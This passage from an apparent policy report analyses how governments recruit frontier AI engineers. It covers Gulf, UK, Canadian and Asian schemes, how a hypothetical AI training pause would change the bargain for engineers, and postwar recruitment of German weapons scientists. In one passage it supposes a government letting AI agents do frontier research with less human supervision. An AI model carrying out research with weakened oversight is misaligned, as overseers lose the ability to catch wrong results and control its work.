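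In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent company is based. The rule does not stop a Gulf institute from employing a Chinese engineer, but it makes it harder for the Gulf to earn money by serving both the US and China. An engineer who moves to Abu Dhabi for the compute also depends on decisions in Washington, not just on the employer. Governments negotiating a pause could use that dependence as leverage.

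### Who comes and who stays

LinkedIn data in Stanford University's annual AI Index have placed the UAE among the countries with the highest net inflow of people with AI skills, relative to its LinkedIn membership. These figures include anyone who lists AI skills, such as a data analyst at a Dubai bank. Nobody has published a count of experienced frontier engineers who moved to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

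State employers in the Gulf probably attract researchers who would not otherwise have moved there. Yao Shunyu could have returned to China without a government programme because Tencent wanted to hire him. The UAE has no private company of its own that trains large models at Tencent's level, so most researchers at MBZUAI and TII would have had little reason to go there without those institutions. The Gulf's recruits are few and the cost of recruiting them is unknown, but state recruitment probably accounts for a larger share of them than it does in China.

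Keeping these people is harder. In the year the best-known Falcon models came out, three members of the LightOn group that worked on Falcon left to found Adaptive ML, a start-up with offices in Paris and New York. They took experience that TII had paid for and could not easily replace. Middle East AI News says that many foreign recruits eventually leave, but gives no figures. A ten-year permit offers more security than an ordinary work visa, but engineers who want a permanent home may prefer a country where residence leads to citizenship.

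The UAE is trying to rely less on foreigners. MBZUAI's Ruwwad fellowship will pay for Emiratis with new doctorates to spend two years at leading universities abroad and then become academics at home. A separate scholarship will support about 350 undergraduates over six years. These schemes could supply capable junior researchers by the early 2030s, but not people who have already led a frontier training run. The best graduates may also receive job offers from California.

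War has made it harder to attract recruits to the region. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services there were still disrupted in September. After the strikes, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops, and the base has been attacked.

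The UAE has begun redesigning the campus. Reuters' sources say it will probably spread later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground or inside mountains. Drone interceptors and electronic jamming will add to the cost. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Humain says the war has not delayed its own building programme.

There is no good evidence on whether the attacks have led AI researchers to leave or turn down offers. MBZUAI still released K2 Horizon six months after the March strikes, so it kept enough of its staff to finish a major project. But some of those staff work in California and France, and people with jobs and children at school in Abu Dhabi may take longer to leave than newcomers take to decide against moving there. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat, pointed out that the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens. MBZUAI can offer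 candidates who are worried about moving to the Gulf a job in Sunnyvale, California, instead.

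## Visas and funded posts in the UK, Canada and other countries

Abu Dhabi's state employers can give a recruit a job, chips and a residence permit together. The UK and Canada depend much more on admission schemes, which provide only the permit. These schemes are cheap and can admit thousands of people at once, but someone else has to supply the job and the compute. An engineer with an offer from Google DeepMind in London may need only a quick visa from the British government, while an equally good engineer without an offer would arrive with no compute to train a model.

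Since 2025 both governments have also paid for research posts, mostly at universities, and the UK has begun to approach specialists directly. The United States prompted some of this by cutting research funding and making one of its main work visas far more expensive.

### The UK's Global Talent visa

The UK's Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in research, the arts and digital technology. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, holders need no sponsoring employer and no minimum salary, and they can settle permanently after three or five years. An engineer on this visa could resign from Google DeepMind, start a company and stay in the country. Employers hiring AI engineers from abroad use the Skilled Worker visa more often. It requires a sponsor and, for most first-time applicants, a salary of at least £41,700, which is far less than any frontier company pays.

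Most applicants for the Global Talent visa first need a specialist body to endorse them as good enough, though winners of certain prizes skip this step. The national academies and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, endorse researchers. Tech Nation endorses people in digital technology, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Talent visa* page. A company engineer would normally apply through Tech Nation, either as a leader or as someone with "exceptional promise". The second category suits people with less than five years in technology, according to the UK government's *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*. If David Luan is right, some of the best frontier engineers have no more experience than that.

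Researchers can also qualify through a senior academic appointment, a fellowship or a grant from an approved funder. In August 2026 the government let more than 100 companies employ people who use the grant route, which it had previously kept mostly for universities and research institutes. UKTN's *UK Global Talent visa further expanded for researchers* (2026) named AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover among them. The law firm Wiggin found the BBC and the Design Museum on the list too.

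The change does little for frontier AI engineers. City AM's *Skilled tech visa applications fall again despite AI talent push* said it allowed more businesses to endorse applicants, but those businesses can only employ or host them. Applicants must still hold a research grant or award from an approved funder, according to the UK government's *UKRI endorsement* (2020) guidance. The immigration firm Fragomen confirmed that the requirements for applicants had not changed. Someone who has spent four years training models at Anthropic is unlikely to have such a grant, and would still use Tech Nation or the Skilled Worker visa.

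The UK issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, about as many as in 2024 and 10 per cent fewer than at the 2023 peak, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Family members received 41 per cent of them, so roughly 3,900 went to specialists, across all fields. The digital technology route brought in just over 5,000 people in its first decade, or about 500 a year, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024). Many were presumably founders, product managers and ordinary software developers.

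City AM reported in August 2026 that applications for skilled technology visas had fallen again. Applications also fall when companies stop hiring, so this doesn't prove that the visas are unattractive. The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, is reviewing how well the immigration system attracts top talent and expects to finish by winter. Its *Letter to the Home Secretary on the MAC's review into talent routes* (2026) also acknowledges the government's commitment to reducing net migration. Attracting talent conflicts with that commitment less in AI than in most fields, because even several hundred frontier engineers would barely change the migration figures.

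### Headhunters and refunds

In June 2025 the UK government set up the Global Talent Taskforce to identify specialists abroad and persuade them to move to the UK. It reports to the prime minister and the chancellor (the finance minister), according to the government's *UK Launches Global Talent Drive to Attract World-Leading Researchers and Innovators*. In January 2026 ministers said they would double its resources, bring in private headhunters and help recruits relocate, starting with AI specialists, according to the government's *Reeves tells Davos*. China's Qiming programme also uses headhunters, though the British taskforce works openly.

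Neither announcement set a recruitment target for the taskforce, so its success is hard to judge. Some potential recruits seem to have had a poor first impression. In *Britain Gets Talent*, Sanders, Katz and Silvary (2026) describe a week they spent reviewing the taskforce's online offer for the Department for Business and Trade. They found the information scattered across several sources, and some users had reported feeling unwelcome. A one-week review can't show how many people gave up as a result, and engineers contacted by a headhunter may never look at the website.

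The cost of a UK visa is a more familiar complaint. Fees, the health surcharge and priority processing cost between £3,000 and £14,000 per person, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). In January 2026 the government promised to refund the fees of selected researchers in AI and other advanced technologies. *The UK must lower immigration costs for all researchers*, by the science funding campaign group CaSE, called this the government's first public admission that fees were a barrier to recruitment.

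Koopman (2026) reported in *AI Minister* that fast-growing companies in certain sectors can now reclaim up to £25,000 a year, enough for one to eight recruits at the prices above. The money could easily matter to a start-up or to a young scientist with children. But £14,000 is little more than 1 per cent of OpenAI's average annual stock award, so the refunds are unlikely to decide where a frontier engineer works. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still asking for more visas for top engineers.

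### British posts and British compute

The UK's main fund for bringing in researchers is the £54 million Global Talent Fund, which runs for five years from 2025. Twelve universities and research institutes share it equally and choose whom to hire. It covers relocation, visas and research costs. The UK government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent* gives the expected number of recruits as 60 to 80, including lead researchers and their team members. That works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per person.

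By June 2026 the government had announced 18 recruits, including ten new ones, some of whom had yet to start. All ten came from universities, five of them in the United States. The UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK, while Horizon Europe performance strengthens* describes their research, which covers fruit-fly brains, eating disorders and the air around offshore wind farms, among other subjects. One uses AI to improve energy systems and another studies AI alongside extended reality, but none has a background in training frontier models.

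Some of the ten recruits might well have moved without the fund. Two early recruits told Times Higher Education that uncertain US research funding and a wish for home comforts had influenced them (*Talent race ‘wide open’, say US researchers heading to UK*, 2025). The psychiatric geneticist Laura Huckins, one of the ten, was returning to the UK after more than a decade in the United States. The fund could still have persuaded them to move by paying for their laboratories.

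The Turing AI Global Fellowships offer leading AI academics up to £5 million each over five years to build a team in the UK, from a total budget of £25 million. A full award spent entirely on hardware would buy about 200 H100 chips at 2025 prices, which is a lot for a university group but very few for a frontier company. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI fellows, but only three were in the scheme that brings AI researchers to the UK. The other 17 will use AI in their own fields, for example to search for dark matter or read a million old wills.

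The offer most likely to interest a frontier engineer comes through Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund the government launched in April 2026. The fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time in young British AI companies. Each company can bring in ten people on visas. The state pays for these visas and promises to decide on them within one working day. The company also gets a direct contact at the Home Office, which runs the visa system, and an introduction to the taskforce for elite recruits.

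More unusually, a company can receive up to one million hours of chip time on the UK's largest AI supercomputers, enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. If the chips matched H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That is above the cap in MIRI's draft treaty but less than half of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

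Sovereign AI therefore provides most of what an ordinary visa leaves out. It suits an experienced engineer who wants to found a company or join a very small one and doesn't need frontier-scale compute. For engineers who need that much compute, the UK still relies on private employers such as Google DeepMind.

### Canada's 10,000 work permits

Canada made the most direct recent attempt to recruit technology workers from another country. By mid-2023, American technology companies had laid off many people, and those on H-1B visas generally had 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Canada offered 10,000 H-1B holders a three-year permit to work for any employer, with work or study permits for their families. The Migration Policy Institute's *Canada's New Tech Talent Strategy Takes Aim at High-Skilled Immigrants* called it highly unusual for a government to target visa holders in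 another country so explicitly.

Canada's offer exploited two other weaknesses in the US system. Most spouses of H-1B holders could not work, and Indians faced a theoretical wait of nearly 200 years for permanent residence because of limits on each nationality. Canada had planned to accept applications for up to a year from 16 July 2023, but it closed the scheme the next day after reaching 10,000 applications.

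This is the closest recent test of a state trying to recruit laid-off engineers. The 10,000 applications clearly came in fast, but it is much less certain how many of the applicants went on to live in Canada. Applying cost a few hundred dollars and did not require resigning, so an engineer in Seattle could treat the permit as insurance against losing a job. Some applicants probably found another US employer and never used the permit.

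The scheme also did not select for skill. Any H-1B holder could apply, including accountants and architects, whether or not they had lost a job. The applications showed that thousands of people wanted a way to stay in North America, but not whether the best AI engineers were among them or whether a Canadian employer could have given them comparable work. The Migration Policy Institute warned at the time that governments control visas much more easily than pay or career prospects.

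Canada turned to H-1B holders again in December 2025. *CIMM* (2025), a parliamentary committee briefing by its immigration department, IRCC, said the department would launch a faster route for them "in the coming months". Two months later, the Government of Canada's *Attracting the world’s best talent to fill Canada’s labour gaps* announced new permanent-residence categories, including one for researchers who had already worked in Canada. It did not mention the H-1B route, though it covered only one part of the government's strategy. It is unclear whether the route has since opened.

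Canada has less room for a large scheme than it had in 2023. IRCC says its efforts to attract talent will not increase the total number of immigrants, so each additional engineer takes a place that someone else could have had.

### The $100,000 H-1B fee

Canada made its promise soon after President Trump issued a proclamation in September 2025 that charged employers $100,000 for each new H-1B visa for a worker outside the United States. The charge did not apply to renewals or to people who already held the visa. The proclamation was to last a year unless the president extended it. The administration later proposed a $103,265 fee, which would keep the cost about the same.

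Other governments saw the American fee as an opportunity. *Rachel Reeves' immigration balancing act* (Eaton, 2026) contrasted it with the refunds that Reeves, then chancellor, was about to announce at Davos. An employer could now save about $100,000 by placing a new foreign recruit in London instead of the United States.

Britta Glennon found that when earlier US limits denied American multinationals H-1B visas, the companies hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon used data from two periods. In 2004 the annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied on the visas much more than those that did not. In 2007 and 2008 so many employers applied that the government held lotteries, so chance decided which of them lost workers. On average, companies added less than half a job abroad for each lost visa,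 though the most international companies added about 0.9.

These were jobs rather than particular people, so a company that could not bring an engineer from Bangalore to California might have hired a different engineer in Vancouver. Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo looked at the migrants themselves and found that skilled immigration to Canada rose after the United States tightened H-1B approvals in 2017. Glennon and Saerom Lee found that a Canadian visa for company founders, introduced in 2013, made immigrants living in the United States 69 per cent more likely to start a company in Canada, although very few had done so before.

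The studies make it likely that US restrictions help Canada and other countries where American companies have large offices. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI engineers, whose employers can afford the one-off $100,000 fee. The fee is about 7 per cent of OpenAI's average annual stock award but more than a year's pay for many postdoctoral researchers, so it should divert academics and junior engineers more than the people who lead training runs.

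An American company can also respond by hiring the same engineer abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, and an engineer who joined either one would live in the UK but work for a US company. Britain would gain a taxpayer and perhaps some knowledge, but its government would have no say over what the engineer worked on.

### Canada's research chairs

Canada's largest response to events in the United States is a plan to recruit about 1,000 researchers for up to C$1.7 billion. IRCC breaks down the money as follows:

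- C$1 billion over 13 years for research chairs, which are well-funded posts at universities
- C$400 million over seven years for the chairs' laboratories and equipment
- C$133.6 million over three years for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers
- up to C$120 million over 12 years for assistant professors.

The Canadian government announced the first 64 chairs in August 2026, in health, the environment, AI and other fields. Forty-eight of the recruits came from the United States, four from the UK and two from China (Nichols, *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline*, 2026). The four highest-paid all came from US institutions (The Canadian Press, *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S*, 2026).

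The 64 chairs will receive C$504 million over eight years, or about C$7.9 million each. At that rate, the money for chairs and equipment would pay for fewer than 200 people, so most of the government's target of 1,000 would have to be students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors, who cost much less. Nichols gives the target as 100, which would make the programme look nearly two-thirds complete, when it had reached about 6 per cent of the government's figure.

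The timing suggests that Canada benefited from American cuts to research funding, which gave established professors an unusual reason to leave. Many of Canada's recruits were leaving places such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, whereas China's youth track had mostly attracted scientists without a faculty post. Cuts like these would give frontier engineers less reason to leave, because few of them depend on federal grants.

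### Europe and the rest of Asia

The EU, France and Japan have also funded research posts since the American cuts. South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong offer easier entry to people with high salaries or strong qualifications. The EU figure is from the June 2025 announcement of the UK's taskforce, and the French figure is from Times Higher Education's *UK finally unveils £54 million global talent scheme* (2025). Governments and universities announced the Asian figures between 2022 and 2025, so some have probably changed.

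| Place | Offer | Target | Money | Recorded arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Choose Europe: grants for researchers who move there | no figure available | €500 million | no figure available |
| France | Choose France for Science: support for research posts | no figure available | €100 million | no figure available |
| Japan | Package to attract foreign researchers | about 500 at Tohoku University alone | ¥100 billion (about $700 million) | no figure available |
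| South Korea | Easier visas for specialists in advanced industries, including AI | 1,000 by 2030 under the K-Tech Pass | mainly visa privileges | no figure available |
| Singapore | ONE Pass: five years' work for any employer, usually for people earning S$30,000 a month | no quota | no grant | about 4,000 approvals in the first year |
| Hong Kong | Top Talent Pass: entry without a job offer for high earners and graduates of leading universities | 35,000 people a year across all talent schemes | no grant | more than 200,000 by mid-2025 across all talent schemes |

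Hong Kong's total is far larger than any other government's because its schemes are open to bankers, accountants and recent graduates in any subject. Most Top Talent Pass arrivals were from mainland China. The total shows that a generous visa can draw many people to a city with plenty of jobs nearby, but it is almost no evidence about AI recruitment.

Singapore's pass suits a frontier engineer better. It requires a salary of about $270,000 a year, which a frontier engineer would easily meet, and lets the holder change employers or start a company without a new permit. The engineer would still need an employer to pay that salary, and few in Singapore train large models. The governments that offer research grants do create jobs, but at universities that lack the compute for frontier training.

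### How many are frontier AI engineers?

Very few, if any, of the recruits these governments have announced appear to be frontier AI engineers. In January and June 2026, the British government described the backgrounds of 14 of the Global Talent Fund's first 18 recruits. Thirteen came from universities and one from a biomedical research institute. Canada's 64 recruits are also academics. Some of the AI specialists among these recruits may have worked on large models earlier in their careers, but neither government says they were hired to train one.

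The funded posts suit academics better than company engineers. A professor in Boston who loses a federal grant can gain a laboratory by moving to Toronto, but an OpenAI engineer who made the same move would lose most of their pay and nearly all of their compute. Universities also choose most of the recruits, and they look for strong publication records, which company engineers often lack.

Frontier engineers move to the UK mostly because a company hires them. Some will be among the about 3,900 specialists who received Global Talent visas in 2025, and others will have come as Skilled Workers. The published totals don't separate engineers who have trained frontier models from other software developers. A fast visa may have helped some frontier engineers accept an offer, though Google DeepMind would presumably have paid the fees and waited a few more weeks for anyone it really wanted.

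## How a pause would change the value of a state's offer

Governments hire few frontier AI engineers today, mainly because private companies offer better pay and far more compute. A training pause would stop those companies from offering frontier work and might reduce what they pay. A government's offer could then become competitive without the government spending more.

### Who counts as idled

An idled engineer is a frontier AI engineer whose usual work the pause has forbidden or made pointless. They may still be on full pay with nothing useful to do. An engineer who loses a lawful job because the company is cutting costs is not idled.

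| Person | Has trained frontier models? | Does the pause stop their usual work? | Idled engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer of AI chips | No | Yes | No |
| Safety researcher who tests existing models | Sometimes | No | No |
| Training engineer who moves to running existing models | Yes | Yes, until the move | Only until the move |

The chip designer is the least obvious case. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so chip designers could lose their work too. A state that could no longer import chips might want a chip designer more than a training engineer. But the two have different skills and work in different labour markets. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers.

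Safety researchers would often be busier, because the draft makes progress on safety a condition for lifting the restrictions. Some would still have no work, because the treaty body could restrict safety research that may also make models more capable, such as using reinforcement learning to make them follow instructions.

An engineer who moves to running existing models would have a lawful job, but its scope might be limited, because Scher and colleagues also want to stop advances in the algorithms that run trained models. The engineer could keep ChatGPT online but might not be allowed to invent a much more efficient way of running it.

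### The two sides of the bargain

An engineer accepts a foreign offer when:

*foreign pay + value of the work and residence > best home option + cost of moving*

All of these amounts are per year, after tax. The value of the work is the pay the engineer would give up to do it. The best home option includes both pay and the value of the work there.

The state makes the offer only if:

*foreign pay ≤ what the engineer adds, given the state's compute*

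A deal is possible if the lowest pay the engineer would accept is no higher than the most the state would pay. Compute affects both amounts. An engineer with sixteen chips can add very little to a national AI programme, however good they are, and would probably find the work dull.

### What a pause would shift

A pause would probably reduce engineers' pay at home, largely because their shares would lose value. Frontier companies give employees shares in stages, often over about four years, and anyone who resigns loses the shares they haven't yet received (unvested shares). A foreign state hiring an engineer with $6 million in unvested shares would have to make up for that loss. If a pause halved the share price, the state would have to make up for only $3 million.

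The price might not fall that far. Investors value these companies partly for their future models, but a company that could keep selling its existing models without paying to train new ones might be more profitable for a few years.

The work a state could offer would change more. A state outside the agreement could offer engineers work on frontier training runs when no lawful employer at home could. A state inside the agreement could openly offer only permitted work, such as adapting an existing model for hospitals, which engineers could probably find at home.

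Legal risk and stigma would make restricted work abroad less attractive. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks penalties could include prison and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If about 5,000 technical staff do this research now, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. The DeepSeek-V3 paper had about 200 authors, so 50 people would be a small team and 500 would be more than enough for a serious project.

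It is less clear whether the law would still apply to an engineer who moved abroad. The draft obliges each party to prevent prohibited research "within its jurisdiction", so an engineer who had emigrated to a non-party might break no law, depending on how their home country wrote its statute. But Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments could consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Engineers living in a party state could not avoid the restrictions by working remotely, because the state would have to stop residents from operating a foreign company's chips in a third country. Scher and colleagues also list sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project, so an engineer who received a generous offer couldn't be sure who had sent it.

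A pause could raise or lower the most that a state would pay. A non-party that kept training would be catching up with a frontier that had stopped moving, which might make each engineer more valuable to it. However, it would lose access to new chips from the coalition, and Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of also stopping non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely. A state with few chips of its own would then have little reason to bid for engineers.

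### A worked example

This example involves a senior pre-training engineer in San Francisco and a state that has not joined the pause, already owns a large stock of chips and doesn't tax salaries. The figures below are all assumptions, in millions of dollars a year after tax.

| | Before the pause | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Home pay, including shares | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of the work at home | 0.5 | 0.2 |
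| Ordinary cost of moving | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal risk and stigma | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of the foreign work and residence | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Lowest foreign pay the engineer would accept** | **2.7** | **1.6** |
| **Most the state would pay** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

The lowest pay an engineer would accept is the sum of the first four rows minus the fifth. Before the pause, the state's best offer is $700,000 a year too low. During the pause, any salary between $1.6 million and $2 million would suit both sides, although the state has not raised its budget.

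Fairly small changes would undo the deal. The lowest acceptable pay would rise to $2.1 million if legal risk and stigma cost the engineer $1 million a year instead of $500,000, or if the employer or the home government raised home pay from $1 million to $1.5 million. A chip shortage that cut the engineer's value to the state to $1.5 million would also undo the deal.

In this example, a counter-offer of $500,000 is enough to block an offer of $2 million, but the home government wouldn't know whom the foreign state was going to approach. Paying an extra $500,000 to each of 1,000 engineers would cost $500 million a year, more than the $400 million that the foreign state would spend on a team of 200.

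At $2 million a year each, that team of 200 people would cost $1.2 billion over three years. This is more than the estimated $750 million that China spent on over 7,600 recruits under the Thousand Talents Plan. It is about 0.13 per cent of Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, so a few governments could easily afford it. The same money would buy about 38,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, and a state that lacked both the team and the chips would have to pay for both.

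A state might not need to pay everyone so much. If David Luan is right that a small experienced core can train the rest, it could pay 30 people $2 million a year each and 170 people $300,000 a year each. That would cost $333 million over three years.

### Sixty days to find a sponsor

The example assumes that the engineer can stay in the United States, but many foreign employees can't stay for long without a job. A regulation reproduced by MyAttorneyUSA, an immigration law site, lets some visa holders stay for up to 60 days after their job ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. It covers H-1B holders and several other groups, including people on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability and L-1 visas for transfers within a company. They can use this grace period once in each authorised stay and generally can't work during it, and the government can shorten it.

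A laid-off engineer must leave when the grace period ends unless they have found a new sponsor or switched to another immigration status. An H-1B holder who finds a sponsor in time may be able to start work as soon as the new employer files a petition, without waiting for approval.

In September 2026, the US government proposed abolishing the grace period, so that holders of these visas would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). The proposal was open for public comment until 10 November and gives no effective date, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026).

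The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, opposes the change. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, argued on its behalf that companies would lose candidates to countries that can hire faster. Employers have an interest in easy hiring, but the point about speed is persuasive because a new US employer would have to wait for the government to approve the petition, then for a visa appointment and the engineer's return.

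The 60-day grace period begins when employment ends, so a company could protect its foreign engineers by keeping them on the payroll, even if they had little to do. If it dismissed them, many would be looking for new sponsors at the same time. A foreign government could then offer them residence, much as Canada did for H-1B holders in 2023.

These engineers would also accept less. An engineer who has to leave the United States anyway will bear most of the ordinary cost of moving whichever job they take. Without that $500,000, the lowest pay the engineer in the example would accept falls from $1.6 million to $1.1 million. It falls further if their best alternative is a worse-paid job in their own country.

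The share of frontier companies' staff on such visas is unknown. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were applying for more H-1B visas while larger technology companies cut back, but application numbers don't show how many current staff depend on one. Carnegie's figures imply that about two-thirds of the NeurIPS 2025 authors working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere. The share on temporary visas is probably much lower, since many of these people will have become permanent residents or citizens.

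### Would they just take other jobs?

Most idled engineers would probably never consider a foreign government's offer. They could run existing models, build AI for drug discovery or robotics, or move into quantitative finance. Some have already made enough from their shares to stop working. Companies that build specialised AI would gladly hire engineers they couldn't afford before.

This objection is probably right about most engineers, but a state wouldn't need most of them. If 95 per cent of 5,000 engineers refused every offer, 250 would remain, which is more than the team in the example. An experienced core of 30 would be 0.6 per cent of the 5,000.

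The objection is stronger as a claim about quality. Most of the scientists who accepted places on China's youth track had no faculty post to give up, and the engineers most open to a foreign offer might likewise be those with the weakest alternatives. The few people able to lead a training run would have the most savings and the best job options elsewhere. A state could therefore fill 200 posts and still have nobody who could direct the work.

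A pause would also give some very able engineers a new reason to leave. Those who thought the pause was a mistake, or who cared about frontier training more than money, might turn down a comfortable job at home. Nobody knows how many engineers feel this way. The number would probably grow as the pause went on, since waiting six months is easier than waiting ten years. Their experience might also stay useful for longer than it does today, because methods would change more slowly while research was restricted, although they would get out of practice.

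### When AI systems do much of the research

How much an engineer adds also depends on how much of the research can be left to AI systems. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to OpenAI data reported by Fortune (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000, a tenth of the company's average stock award in 2025. OpenAI was still spending far more on a typical researcher than on that researcher's agents.

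Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company's data also suggest its models have sped up debugging and research. Experience of earlier runs seems to help most with debugging.

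If this continues, states may eventually have no reason to bid for engineers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Scher points out that most AI research needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at it. A government would then do better to spend its $1.2 billion on chips, or on obtaining a model that could do the research.

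Until then, automation could make a few people much more valuable. Suppose a state would pay $400 million a year for the work of 200 engineers, and 20 people directing AI agents could do the same work. The state could pay each of the 20 up to $20 million a year, minus a share of the cost of running the agents, and would have little use for the other 180. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading US company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Somebody would still have to decide what these systems should work on and notice when their results were wrong.

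The evidence from 2026 fits this second possibility better. A recruiter told Business Today that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "do whatever it takes" attitude to hiring. They would hardly need that attitude if agents could already replace their best researchers. According to Fortune, OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. But a government that cared less about safety might let agents work with less supervision, and so need fewer people.

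Recruits would be worth such high pay only in a country that had good agents. Companies in states that joined the pause could refuse to serve a foreign training project, and Scher suggests checking whether AI models are being used for restricted research. A state outside the pause could run freely downloadable models instead, but these are some months behind the best closed ones, and running them would use chips that the state also needed for training. An engineer who directs hundreds of agents at OpenAI could be much less productive in such a state.

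The timing of a pause therefore matters a great deal. A pause would stop companies from training better models, so automation would stay near the level it had already reached, except for any progress by non-parties and secret projects. If the pause began in 2027, a few hundred engineers could stay extremely valuable for as long as it lasted. With a pause that began in 2029, states might bid for chips and copies of models instead, if Clark is right.

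## How states bid for idled weapons scientists after 1945 and 1991

Governments have twice faced something like the situation a training pause would create. In 1946 the Allies banned weapons research in occupied Germany, and after 1991 the Soviet collapse left a huge weapons establishment without enough money to pay its scientists. In both cases foreign states tried to hire the scientists, and other states tried to prevent this, sometimes by offering them jobs or grants. Egypt's rocket programme, which hired German engineers in the early 1960s, is a third, smaller case.

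### The research ban in Germany

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed Germany jointly through the Allied Control Council, which adopted Law No. 25 on 29 April 1946. The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) sets out rules that resemble those in MIRI's draft treaty, with some work banned, some needing permission and the rest under supervision:

- Applied research was illegal if it was mainly military or concerned a listed subject, such as nuclear physics, aerodynamics or rocket propulsion.
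- Applied research on a second list of subjects needed written permission from the commander of the occupation zone.
- Basic research was illegal if it was mainly military, or if it needed installations so large or specialised that they would be valuable for military work.
- Other research could continue, but only at establishments that the zone commander had authorised.

These establishments had to register their technical staff and report every four months on their funding and who was in charge of each project. The maximum penalty for violations was death. The Control Council made clear that past weapons work was not in itself a reason to dismiss anyone, so a rocket engineer could in principle take a permitted job.

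The Soviet commander signed the law along with the other three commanders. Meanwhile, hundreds of Germans in the Soviet zone were making drawings of the V-2, Germany's wartime ballistic missile, and restarting its production. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports that two weeks after the law, Stalin signed a secret decision to move this work and its German experts to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. The ban applied only to Germany, so all four occupiers could use German rocket engineers in their own countries without breaking it, whereas a training pause would also bind its own members.

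### How the occupiers recruited

The Soviet Union took the most German experts, mainly by force. It brought in about 3,000 between 1945 and 1947 (Mick, *Serving Two Dictators*). On one night in October 1946, Soviet forces put some 2,300 of them on trains with their families. Britain recruited more than 800 (Hall 2019, *A Completely Open Race*). The American programme, later called Paperclip, began in July 1945, and *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann 2023) counts 642 arrivals under it and related programmes by the end of 1952.

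| State | Specialists | Main methods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 3,000 | deportation, some voluntary contracts | Mick |
| Britain | more than 800 | evacuation, contracts | Hall |
| United States | 642 | contracts, later permanent residence | Hagmann |
| France | no figure available | enticement, at least one seizure | Hall |

The American total varies a lot between accounts. A common figure for the years up to 1959 is about 1,600. The US National Archives hold about 1,700 case files, but some are for people who never left Europe. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that about 900 specialists came from Germany and Austria.

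The western Allies also used coercion alongside good offers. In 1945, British forces removed 250 experts and their families from areas they were about to hand over to the Soviet Union, and Stalin protested at the Potsdam conference. The French seized Otto Ambros, a chemical weapons specialist, on his way to a detention centre and put him to work. DW's *Secret Documents* (2007) describes declassified files on a British unit that abducted German scientists for several years after the war.

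Deporting specialists brought them in quickly but didn't keep them productive. In 1946 the German rocket team in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than Wernher von Braun's team in the United States. After the Germans were deported to the Soviet Union, Soviet managers isolated them and gave the job of building rockets to Soviet engineers. Many of the Germans worked hard at first, hoping this would get them sent home. When it didn't, they concluded that new ideas would only prolong their stay and stopped offering them. In 1949 thirteen specialists at one institute stayed away from work for a week after their contracts ran out.

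Historians disagree about how much the German recruits contributed to Soviet rocketry. They probably saved the Soviet Union time in copying the V-2, but some accounts give them little influence after 1947. According to War on the Rocks, the programme still relied heavily on German guidance specialists after the first launches in October 1947, when at least one rocket strayed up to 180 kilometres off course. Both accounts could be right if the Germans mattered for the V-2 but much less for later rockets.

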